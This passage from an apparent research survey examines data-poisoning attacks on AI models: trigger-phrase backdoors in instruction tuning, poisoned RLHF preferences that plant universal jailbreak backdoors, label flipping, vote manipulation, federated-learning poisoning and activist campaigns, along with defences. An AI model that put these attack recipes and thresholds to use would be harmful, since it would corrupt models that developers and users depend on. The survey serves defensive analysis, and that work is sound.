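Because product claims survived rewriting best, Graf and colleagues used them to test whether comments can change a model. They chose three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault; Boeing and Airbus; and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company, planted 40 of them in the training data and kept 20 for testing.

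The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on web text from Dolma 3, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Each model was then trained on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. Each test question came with two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped. A model's score was the share of questions for which it gave the attacker's answer the higher probability. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

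The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size.

| Model size | 0.001%, before tuning | 0.01%, before tuning | 0.1%, before tuning | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.01%, after tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
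| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the poison clearly changed the models' preferences. At the lowest rate, 0.001%, it seems to have affected larger models more, but those models were also trained on more poison. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at that rate the smallest model's training data included about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest model's about 520,000.

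The number of poisoned tokens predicts the change in a model's score before tuning better than the poisoning rate does. About 2.6 million poisoned tokens raised the smallest model's score by 18.6 points, and 2.8 million raised the 709-million-parameter model's score by 17.6, at a tenth of the poisoning rate. This is surprising because the attack has no trigger, so clean text about the same companies could dilute it. But the larger models were also trained on larger datasets in this experiment, which could have hidden the dilution.

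After tuning, most of the effect was gone, especially in larger models. At the highest poisoning rate, about 40% of the original change remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, the remaining two or three points are hard to distinguish from chance.

The poison's format also affected how much of its effect survived tuning. Graf and colleagues compared text labelled as a conversation between a user and an assistant, text labelled only as question and answer, and unlabelled text. At the highest poisoning rate, all three raised scores by 17 to 21 points before tuning. After tuning, the largest model kept 2.6 points of the increase from conversations and 2.2 from questions and answers, but none from unlabelled text, which looks most like an ordinary comment.

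Similar preferences survived post-training in earlier experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues. Their stronger result might be due to their chat-formatted poison or their different post-training procedure, so defenders can't rely on the effect disappearing as it did in the newer study.

Even at the lowest rate, the largest model requires 520,000 tokens, or about 10,400 comments. The attacker would have to post roughly 260,000 comments for that many to survive moderation. This produces a shift of 11 points before tuning and about 2 afterwards, and the model still might not recommend the company in a conversation.

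### Defences

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the main article. Trafilatura, a widely used extraction program, includes comments by default but lets developers switch this off. Doing so would keep out poisoned comments wherever the program recognises comments correctly, but it would also discard genuine discussions, which many developers want to keep.

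Another suggestion is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This keeps more text than removing every comment, but it penalises honest sites that allow such posts. The researchers also propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and flagging new comments. Honest people also add comments between crawls, so a flag can only mark text for closer inspection.

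Website owners can require accounts, limit how quickly people post and use moderation tools that look for repetitive comments. They already have a reason to do so, because spam annoys their readers. WordPress runs most pages that have comments, so a change to its defaults could affect many sites at once, though the existing rule about first comments provides some protection.

The poison itself is harder to find when it resembles ordinary text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and found that most configurations of its anomaly filters detected none of the poison.

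A filter that examines the whole dataset has more evidence to use, because an attacker usually has to repeat the same claim or trigger in many places. *TraceGuard* (2026) searches for these repeated patterns in collections of images and captions, without needing an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations, but it also removed good examples from clean datasets and is still vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it.

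## Contractors, users, devices and employees as sources of poisoned data

Besides collecting text from the web, developers get data directly from people. They pay annotators, accept example tasks from volunteers, record users' votes on answers and gather updates from phones. These contributors avoid most of the steps where an outsider's text gets lost, but each supplies only part of the data, which may be too little for an attack.

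### Instruction examples from volunteers and users

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, considered an attacker who can't see the model's parameters but adds 50 to 500 examples to an instruction dataset that anyone can submit to, such as Super-NaturalInstructions. In the first experiment, the attacker wanted the model to judge any text containing a chosen phrase, "James Bond", as positive, even in tasks with no poisoned examples.

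They searched existing texts for those with the highest values of

φ(x) = N(number of times x contains the phrase) − N(probability that a model calls x positive)

where N rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1. A text with a high score repeats the phrase and looks negative to a model. If its label is "positive", training pushes the model to explain the label by the phrase.

The training set had ten tasks with about 500 examples each, so 100 poisoned examples were roughly 2% of the data. When these had wrong labels, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the trigger phrase, averaged over 13 tasks it had not trained on. With correct labels, the rate was 55.6% for 100 poisoned examples and 77.6% for 400. Correctly labelled poison is weaker, but it still works if the developer discards contributors' answers and writes new ones. It therefore suits a user who can submit only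 prompts.

A volunteer who contributes a single task may have trouble with more ambitious attacks. Wan and colleagues also tried to make a model trained on a collection of 756 tasks fail at any task when the trigger phrase appeared. When they put 756 poisoned examples into two tasks, the phrase lowered accuracy by 10.6 points, little more than the 8.1-point drop in a clean model. The phrase lowered accuracy by 43 to 46 points when they spread the same number of examples over 36 tasks.

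Developers can remove some of this poison by discarding the examples that a partly trained model finds hardest to predict. In the first experiment, discarding 6.3% of the training set this way removed half the poison and cut the misclassification rate to 35.2%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 3%. The timing matters because after six passes through the data, the model had learned the poison too, and the developer would have had to discard 53.2% of the training set to remove half the poison.

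### Preference data and the reward model

Annotators who compare answers have less control than people who write them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each response a score that predicts these choices:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

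If A scores 2 points higher than B, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers A is about 88%. The language model then generates responses to prompts, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores highly.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and always prefers the more harmful response. The annotator wants the word to unlock harmful answers to any request. To simulate this, the researchers altered a public set of about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had collected.

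Corrupting the reward model was easy. A clean reward model with 7 billion parameters preferred the safer response in 73% of test pairs, with or without the secret word. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) reduced this to 42.5% when the word was present, and poisoning 5% reduced it to 28.2%. Accuracy without the word did not fall.

The attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, for the backdoor to reach the final language model, though 3% was enough if the reinforcement learning ran for two passes instead of one or if the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder. Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They suggested that RLHF resists small amounts of poison because it already has to handle disagreement among annotators. The annotator also has no control over the second stage, where the reward model scores new responses.

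Even the 5% figure depends on conditions that favour the attacker. The developer has to reuse the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning, because otherwise that training includes no prompts with the secret word. The experiment also assumed that nobody checks the labels.

### The share one annotator can supply

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which first described the dataset, reported that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers were choosing which workers to keep, an average of about 4% each. As a rough comparison, if the same proportions held for the comparisons about harmful requests, one prolific worker could have supplied eight times the data needed to poison the reward model. The same worker could have come close to the 5% needed to poison the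 final model, but only by poisoning every comparison they produced. Two such workers could have exceeded it.

Wrong choices would not have stood out, because Bai and colleagues did not filter workers by how often others agreed with their labels, and their own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. But the team did spot-check the prolific workers' writing, and a reviewer might well have noticed the same odd word at the end of every prompt.

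Each person has much less influence in a larger pool of annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) released 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, an average of about 65 each, or 0.03% of the total. At that average, poisoning 0.5% of the dataset would take 18 annotators, and poisoning 5% would take 180. The most active person held 249 conversations, which at four comparisons each would be about 1,000 comparisons, or 0.4% of the total.

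These calculations apply if the attack needs to poison a fixed share of the dataset. If it needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, as other fine-tuning attacks seem to, a busy annotator could supply 212 comparisons in a dataset of any size, though nearly everyone in that pool would still be unable to supply 2,100. Rando and Tramèr did not vary the size of the dataset, so their results don't show whether the attack needs a fixed share or a fixed number.

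### Editing a finished set of comparisons

An annotator controls only their own comparisons, while someone who can edit the finished dataset can choose the most useful labels to flip. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses this second attacker for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In a simplified version of DPO, flipping one label changes the gradient by

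βσ(z)v − (−β(1 − σ(z))v) = βv

Here v is the difference between the numerical descriptions of the two responses, β is a training setting, and σ(z) is the probability the model currently gives to the original label. Because σ(z) cancels out, the attacker can calculate the effect of each flip without knowing the model's current parameters, and look for the smallest set of flips whose effects add up to the desired change.

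*SAFER* (2025) tested label flips on real reward models, at rates from 0.5% to 5%. When it chose which labels to flip by the size of the reward difference, one model's safety score fell from about 90 at the lowest rate to 78 at the highest, but its ordinary chat score also fell, from 89 to 58. Choosing them by the model's internal safety-related features did much less damage to chat, which would make the attack harder to notice. An ordinary annotator couldn't choose labels in either way, because they have neither the whole dataset nor a model to examine.

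Adding comparisons seems to be less efficient. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), theoretical work from 2025 proved that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a large poisoned set to mislead RLHF.

### Votes from ordinary users

Some developers also train on the upvotes and downvotes that users give a chatbot's answers. A user can't write the answer but can influence it through the prompt. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack in which a user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rewards it for choosing the false one. The researchers simulated these votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained models with about 7 billion parameters on the mixture.

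In one test, 200 of 2,000 training examples supported a false claim about an invented animal. After training, the model chose that claim in 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%. When the attacker could instead write the training examples directly, the model chose it in 97% of questions.

The difference was much larger when the model had to answer in its own words. The attacker who could write the examples succeeded 93% of the time, but the model trained on the user's votes reverted to its earlier answers about the animal. A preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000 produced the false content in only 16% of open answers. Insecure code was an exception, with 200 poisoned examples in 2,000 leading the model to write the insecure pattern in 60% of open coding tasks. This may be because the model could already produce that pattern and training only had to make it more likely.

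For false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% without poison. Hillel and colleagues concluded that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. A single user could plausibly cast 100 votes, but the result comes from two-option questions, and 10,000 examples may be far fewer than a popular chatbot collects. With the DPO training method, the effect was only 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones.

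The table compares what these attacks needed with what one person might supply.

| Data | Amount the attack needed | What one person might supply |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction examples (Wan and colleagues) | 100 examples, about 2%, across five tasks | One or a few tasks in an open collection |
| Comparisons, to corrupt the reward model (Rando and Tramèr) | 212, or 0.5% | About 4% in a small team, 0.03% in a large pool |
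| Comparisons, to corrupt the final model (Rando and Tramèr) | About 2,100, or 5% | The same |
| Votes, to change a two-option answer (Hillel and colleagues) | 100, or about 1% | Hundreds of votes, but a tiny share on a popular service |

### Choosing who judges what

A contractor who runs the annotation work may be able to skew the data without any dishonest labels. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies a manager who decides which people judge which items but can't alter their judgments. Suppose one annotator is strict about medical advice and another about violent stories. Assigning each the subject they are strict about produces more "unsafe" ratings than swapping the assignments, although both answer honestly.

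The manager uses past judgments to predict how each person would rate each item, then assigns people to items so that the sum of the predicted ratings for those assignments is as high or as low as possible. Each person still judges the same number of items, and each item still gets the same number of judges. In the experiments on chatbot safety, the mix of demographic groups judging each item also stayed the same.

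The effects varied widely. In one test, a model trained on the steered ratings flagged 72% of new chatbot responses as unsafe, compared with 16% under assignments that ignored past judgments. In another, the figures were 5% and 0%. When the task was rating hazards in road videos, steering moved the average score up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100.

The labellers all answer honestly, so the poisoning rate as usually measured would be zero, and a search for false labels would find nothing. An organisation can limit the manager's influence by making some assignments by a rule that ignores past judgments. In the road-video test, this narrowed the gap between the models steered up and those steered down.

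### Phones that train a shared model

In federated learning, the data stays with the contributors. A server sends the current model to a selection of devices, each device trains it on local data, and the server combines the resulting changes:

new model = old model + Σ wᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the update from device i and wᵢ is its weight, usually based on how much data the device holds. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses this method to predict the next word. An attacker can poison a device's local data. With deeper control of the device, they can send any update they like, which is a more powerful method called model poisoning.

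*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that research on these attacks assumed far too many compromised devices. Leading attack papers assumed up to 25%, and defence papers up to 50%. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. Based on surveys and discussions among experts, Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed ceilings of 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

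Shejwalkar and colleagues based their argument mainly on cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and take control of their operating systems, rent a network of hacked devices, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the training software. Buying 100,000 phones, which is 0.01% of a billion, would cost $2.5 million before any of that work. The researchers added that a team able to do all this could make more money from stolen logins or ransomware.

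They then tested attacks that try to lower a model's accuracy for everyone, against a server that simply averages the updates.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

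The researchers conclude from these results that simple averaging is highly robust. That description is fair for data poisoning, but losing nine or ten points of accuracy to one device in 10,000 is serious. Their case is stronger when the server uses a defence that needs little computation, such as shrinking any update whose size exceeds a limit. Accuracy then fell by less than one point in most settings, even with 1% of devices compromised.

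The study covers only attacks on general accuracy, so it doesn't show that backdoors are harmless within its ceilings. In Gboard's case, a ceiling of 0.1% would also allow a million compromised phones, which could matter if a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

### Later work on compromised devices

Some researchers accepted the criticism. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an attack designed to work within the proposed limits. Others continued to assume that attackers control larger shares of devices. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 devices but compromised between 1% and 30% of them, so even the smallest share it tested was 100 times the proposed ceiling for model poisoning.

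*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also argues that idealised tests overstate the danger. It points out that servers pick devices at random, while many papers let the attacker take part in every round. If a server picks 10 of 100 devices each round, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of controlling at least four of the 10 must compromise about 71 devices. A particular device has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked five rounds in a row.

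The conditions in those examples are hard for an attacker to meet. With 10 compromised devices out of 100, at least one takes part in about 67% of rounds, and the chance that at least one takes part in five rounds in a row is about 13%. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset under more realistic conditions. Yet they treated 1% to 10% as a practical range, at least ten times the earlier ceiling for data poisoning. Both groups conclude that unrealistic assumptions make attacks look more effective, but they disagree about what a realistic attacker can control.

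The defences also help only if platforms use them, and 11 of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues listed had no stated protection against poisoning.

### Sensors with the same weakness

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues make the opposite argument for industrial data. Their point about sensors with shared vulnerabilities leads them to call large poisoned shares realistic. If the attacker pays F to find a flaw and c for each extra device, compromising m devices costs

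F + cm

Buying phones costs an attacker at least $25 per device, so the total grows with each one. Exploiting a flaw shared by many sensors may have a high fixed cost, but the added cost per sensor is close to zero. If one supplier made 40% of a factory's sensors, a single flaw in them could give the attacker control of up to 40% of the readings.

A large share also lets the attacker make each false reading less conspicuous. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues represent this choice as

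α × (damage to the model) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

and have the attacker maximise it. When α is 1, only damage counts. Some defences then helped only while less than about 15% of the data was poisoned, and above that they made the model worse. When α was 0.1, most defences left the model less accurate than no defence at all.

The two positions are compatible, because a billion people's phones are harder to compromise together than the sensors in one plant. But the cost argument about phones is weaker if a popular app has a flaw that works on all of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention this possibility and reply mainly that such an attacker would have more rewarding uses for the flaw. That may be true of an attacker who wants money, but not of one whose aim is sabotage. The claim about sensors also has little direct evidence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on standard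 datasets about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, and did not measure how many sensors an intruder could take over.

### Employees and intruders

Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an attacker who controls more than 10% of an app's devices is most likely an insider at the company behind it. That person could probably control the server as well, and would have no need to poison phones. Similarly, in other kinds of training, someone who can change the code or the parameters, like the malicious contractor in BadNets, has more direct options than altering data.

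The best-known case of an insider interfering with training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said its commercial models were unaffected, and that online reports of damage to more than 8,000 processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

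The case shows that a junior person with legitimate access to shared computing systems can disrupt other people's training runs. It isn't a documented case of data poisoning, since ByteDance's statement described interference with training tasks, not false training data. A backdoor is useful only if nobody notices it, and disrupted training draws attention, so the case also doesn't show that an insider could plant a backdoor and keep it hidden until release.

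Intruders can get write access without knowing anyone at the company. In December 2023 the firm Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,600 working access tokens for Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. People had left the tokens, which programs use in place of passwords, in public code. Of these tokens, 655 let the holder change files, including 77 that covered organisations' accounts.

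An attacker with such a token, unlike someone who buys an expired domain, could alter a stored dataset, including its labels. The exposed tokens show that strangers could get this access by searching, with few resources, but not that anyone used it to poison data. A changed file would affect only people who downloaded it afterwards, and Hugging Face keeps earlier versions, so a developer who had pinned one would still receive the original.

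## Poisoning campaigns seen so far

Carlini and colleagues searched image datasets for pictures that someone had swapped through expired domains, but they found no attacks. Since then, activists and artists have openly tried to corrupt training data, and a network of pro-Russian websites may be trying too.

News reports about these campaigns often fail to distinguish between a campaign publishing misleading text, a developer training a model on it, and the text changing the model. Developers may never train on the text, and training on it may not measurably change the model. Showing that the text changed a model requires comparing that model with a similar one trained without the text.

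A false statement in a chatbot's answer isn't enough to show that its training data was poisoned, because many chatbots and search engines look up web pages as they answer. In this process, called live retrieval, a program finds relevant pages and adds their text to the model's input, and the model answers from that text without any change to its parameters. A false post can appear in answers as soon as the search finds it and can disappear when the company blocks the page, while an error learned in training stays until the developer changes the model.

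### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain began in early January 2026. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project's members use its website to call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and say they want to "inflict damage" on it. An unnamed project insider told the news site The Register that the members work at major US AI companies.

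The project asks website owners to have their servers forward crawlers' page requests to Poison Fountain, which generates a new piece of faulty text or code for each request and sends it back. Owners can do this without access to any AI company, because they decide what their own sites serve.

*Anti-AI in the Wild*, by Zhang and colleagues, studies the people behind such tools and what the tools produce. The researchers collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from November 2022 to June 2026. They used a keyword search and a language model to identify 3,312 posts about specific actions against AI, such as blocking crawlers or altering images. Only 151 of these posts (4.6%) concerned data poisoning, and 59 of those came from Poison Fountain's own forum. The project's developer wrote more than half of the forum's posts with a known author, so the campaign seems to depend heavily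 on one person.

The researchers also gathered 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and checked 322 of them by hand. They found at least one error in 68% of those, such as a false fact, a nonexistent function or faulty logic. One sports report mentioned the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist.

### From the crawler to a dataset

Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl saved 14 documents from Poison Fountain, ten of code and four of text. Common Crawl's monthly releases have averaged about 2.4 billion documents, so roughly one document in a billion came from Poison Fountain. All 14 came from the developer's own web address, and the one independent Poison Fountain site that Zhang and colleagues checked did not appear in the archive.

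The true number could be higher, because the researchers could check only addresses that someone had disclosed on Reddit. They couldn't search the archive for a known phrase, because Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, and each error they confirmed appeared only once in their 2,000 responses.

They found more material from tarpits, programs that waste crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of generated pages. The archive held 495 different documents from the website of one tarpit, Nepenthes. The researchers also found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a public training dataset, among 443 million documents from two 2025 crawls. The crawl that contained it had captured 34 Nepenthes pages, and the researchers' copy of FineWeb's filters kept 3% of such pages, so they would expect about one to get through.

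That page is direct evidence that a tool's output entered a released training set. Anyone who trains on that part of FineWeb may train on the page, but a single page of nonsense is unlikely to have a measurable effect. The FineWeb release ended with June 2025 crawls, before Poison Fountain began, so it can't show whether Poison Fountain's output enters training sets.

### What the filters check

Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's text through the same three public filtering procedures they had tested on ordinary web pages. The table shows how much of the text survived, alongside the figures for ordinary web pages and for real software documentation, which most of the poison resembles.

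| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages in all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages that passed the language filter | 33.2% | 46.8% | not reported |

DCLM's full procedure kept only 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text. Its quality classifier, which is one step of that procedure, rated 42.6% of the text good enough to keep when tested alone, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages.

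FineWeb and C4 kept a larger share of the poison than of unfiltered web pages, largely because only 28.1% of the web pages were in English. Among pages that passed the language filter, FineWeb kept ordinary pages at a much higher rate than poison, while C4 kept both at similar rates.

None of the procedures removed the poison because it was wrong. A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals, and it removed an even larger share of the real documentation. The researchers' own tarpit pages were meaningless with or without punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, but removing that punctuation cut survival under FineWeb's procedure from 91.9% to 16.4%.

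Faulty code is even harder for these filters to catch. The filtering procedure for StarCoder2, a family of code models, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About two thirds of the poisoned code had errors before filtering, and about the same share did afterward. However, StarCoder2's developers collected code from public repositories, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to one.

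Poisoned text from the three published attacks mentioned earlier passed quality filters about as often as clean text. For two of the attacks, one set of quality rules accepted the poisoned versions slightly more often than the clean ones. The poison had made short documents longer or replaced brief refusals with full answers, and both changes make text more likely to pass those rules.

### Why this doesn't show damage to a model

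Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this output, and they tested public filters rather than those of a large AI company. The survival rates they measured help estimate the probability of inclusion, but not what happens afterwards.

The experiments with 250 poisoned documents can't fill that gap either, because those documents all contained the same trigger followed by the same kind of response. Poison Fountain's errors differ from one document to the next, so they give a model no single false pattern to learn. Many such errors could still make a model's code worse in general, but this damage probably depends on the poisoned share of the data. Halder and colleagues measured this kind of damage only with gibberish and text that switches language, not with plausible but faulty code.

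*Train in Vain* (2026) tests a way for code owners to protect their code by altering it so that it still works but is less useful for training. Models fine-tuned on a dataset with 10% altered code did substantially worse on programming tests than models fine-tuned on the original. For one model, StarCoderBase, altering 1% was enough to cancel most of the benefit of fine-tuning, though even that share is far larger than any documented for Poison Fountain. In some settings, models trained on code altered by competing methods did better than models trained on the original code, so faulty-looking data isn't always harmful.

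### Artists' image tools

Artists who post work on their own pages control both the picture and the words around it. Nightshade, a tool released in January 2024, lets them alter a picture in ways people barely notice. An image generator that trains on the altered picture learns a wrong association for the words that accompany it. Glaze, an older tool, is meant to stop generators from copying an artist's style.

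Zhang and colleagues report that Nightshade's creators showed that fewer than 100 poisoned images can corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, produces for a particular prompt. The researchers chose the model's training data themselves. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, which shows a lot of interest, but the download count doesn't measure how many altered pictures people posted or how many a developer used.

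Developers may also be able to undo the changes. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that protections of this kind weaken when developers adapt their training or enlarge the images first. Scepticism also appeared in 77% of 252 Reddit threads about Nightshade, and 64% contained claims about its effectiveness. Artists who only want to keep their pictures out of training might still succeed if developers avoid the images because they could be poisoned.

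### r/poisonai and the rabies story

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai, which some reports call r/poison, post absurd stories in the hope that AI models will repeat them. One post announced that US regulators had classified vanilla soy lattes as three-bean soup. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action because the group was "clearly satire".

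The group's best-known success came in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's Search Assist told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traces the story to r/poisonai. It reports that the website WKNA49 then presented the story as news. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and corrected the answer.

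This was almost certainly live retrieval. DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and writes a short answer with links to its sources. Training is also an unlikely cause because the story gave 7 June as the date of death and the database dates the incident to 25 June, which would have left a developer about 18 days to collect the story, train on it and release the model.

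Some accounts still attribute these incidents to poisoned training data. OECD's machine-written summary, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), attributes the chatbot's false answer partly to training. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, discusses a journalist who got ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to praise his talent for eating hot dogs. Despite the title, the cause was probably retrieval in that case too, since Google's AI search looks up pages as it answers.

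Companies have a commercial reason to influence retrieval. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes firms that sell product mentions on Reddit specifically to change what AI search tools recommend. These firms can check within days whether the mentions worked, while someone hoping to influence training can't.

The group's posts may still end up in training data, since developers use a lot of Reddit text. Even then, a huge amount of accurate news about the president would outweigh a false report of his death.

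### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, states that the network includes more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

The network publishes a lot of material but has few human readers. The Decoder reported that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Disinformation researchers at the American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that the material was aimed at chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes their warning about "LLM grooming", an attempt to influence language models by flooding the web. The operators can publish whatever they like on their own sites. Ridl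 adds that Viginum documented links to the network in Wikipedia articles, which could make its pages easier for search engines to find.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. NewsGuard described the problem less specifically than many readers, who took the result as proof of poisoned training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, later defined grooming in terms of what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize".

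Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, challenged the result. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring method, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, in April 2025, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Four separate users in each of two cities repeated every prompt, which produced

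4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 users × 13 prompts = 416 answers

Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) referred to Pravda websites. Those references appeared almost entirely in answers to very specific questions that mainstream news hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable information. They argued that if grooming had worked, the references would have appeared across all kinds of questions. In an informal test described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot also rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories.

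The criticism of the 33% figure is persuasive, but the new test was small, used only English prompts and ran on a single day. Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps in news coverage, whether or not that is its strategy.

Neither test isolates the effect of training. Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary websites, where live search can supply the answer, and a citation mainly shows what the search found. Of the 21 false answers, only four used Pravda links to support the false claim. The other 17 could have come from training, other websites or plain error. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda references came from Copilot, so the number of references is a poor measure of what a model learned.

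Testing models without live search would come closer to showing that their training data was poisoned, but a wrong answer could still have another cause. *Friend or Foe* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared downloadable models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users. When asked in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model was the least resistant to Russian disinformation, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. The paper found that the mix of training text, the languages covered and the form of the question mattered more than which country a model was meant for. A model can therefore repeat propaganda even if no one targeted its training data.

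### What developers have done about it

*TildeOpen LLM* describes a precaution against the Pravda network. The developers removed websites under EU sanctions and the network's domains from their training data, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. They believe no one had used this approach in training a language model before. They cite other organisations' findings about the network as their reason, but don't show that Pravda articles had changed a model.

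Blocking domains keeps out the network's own pages, but the same claims appear on other sites. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) used trained readers to check whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported recurring Russian propaganda claims. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported the claims, because many were on mainstream websites. Language models that read the pages did better, but the smaller ones often mistook an article about a claim for one that endorsed it. A developer who used one of these smaller models as a filter could remove articles that debunk the propaganda.
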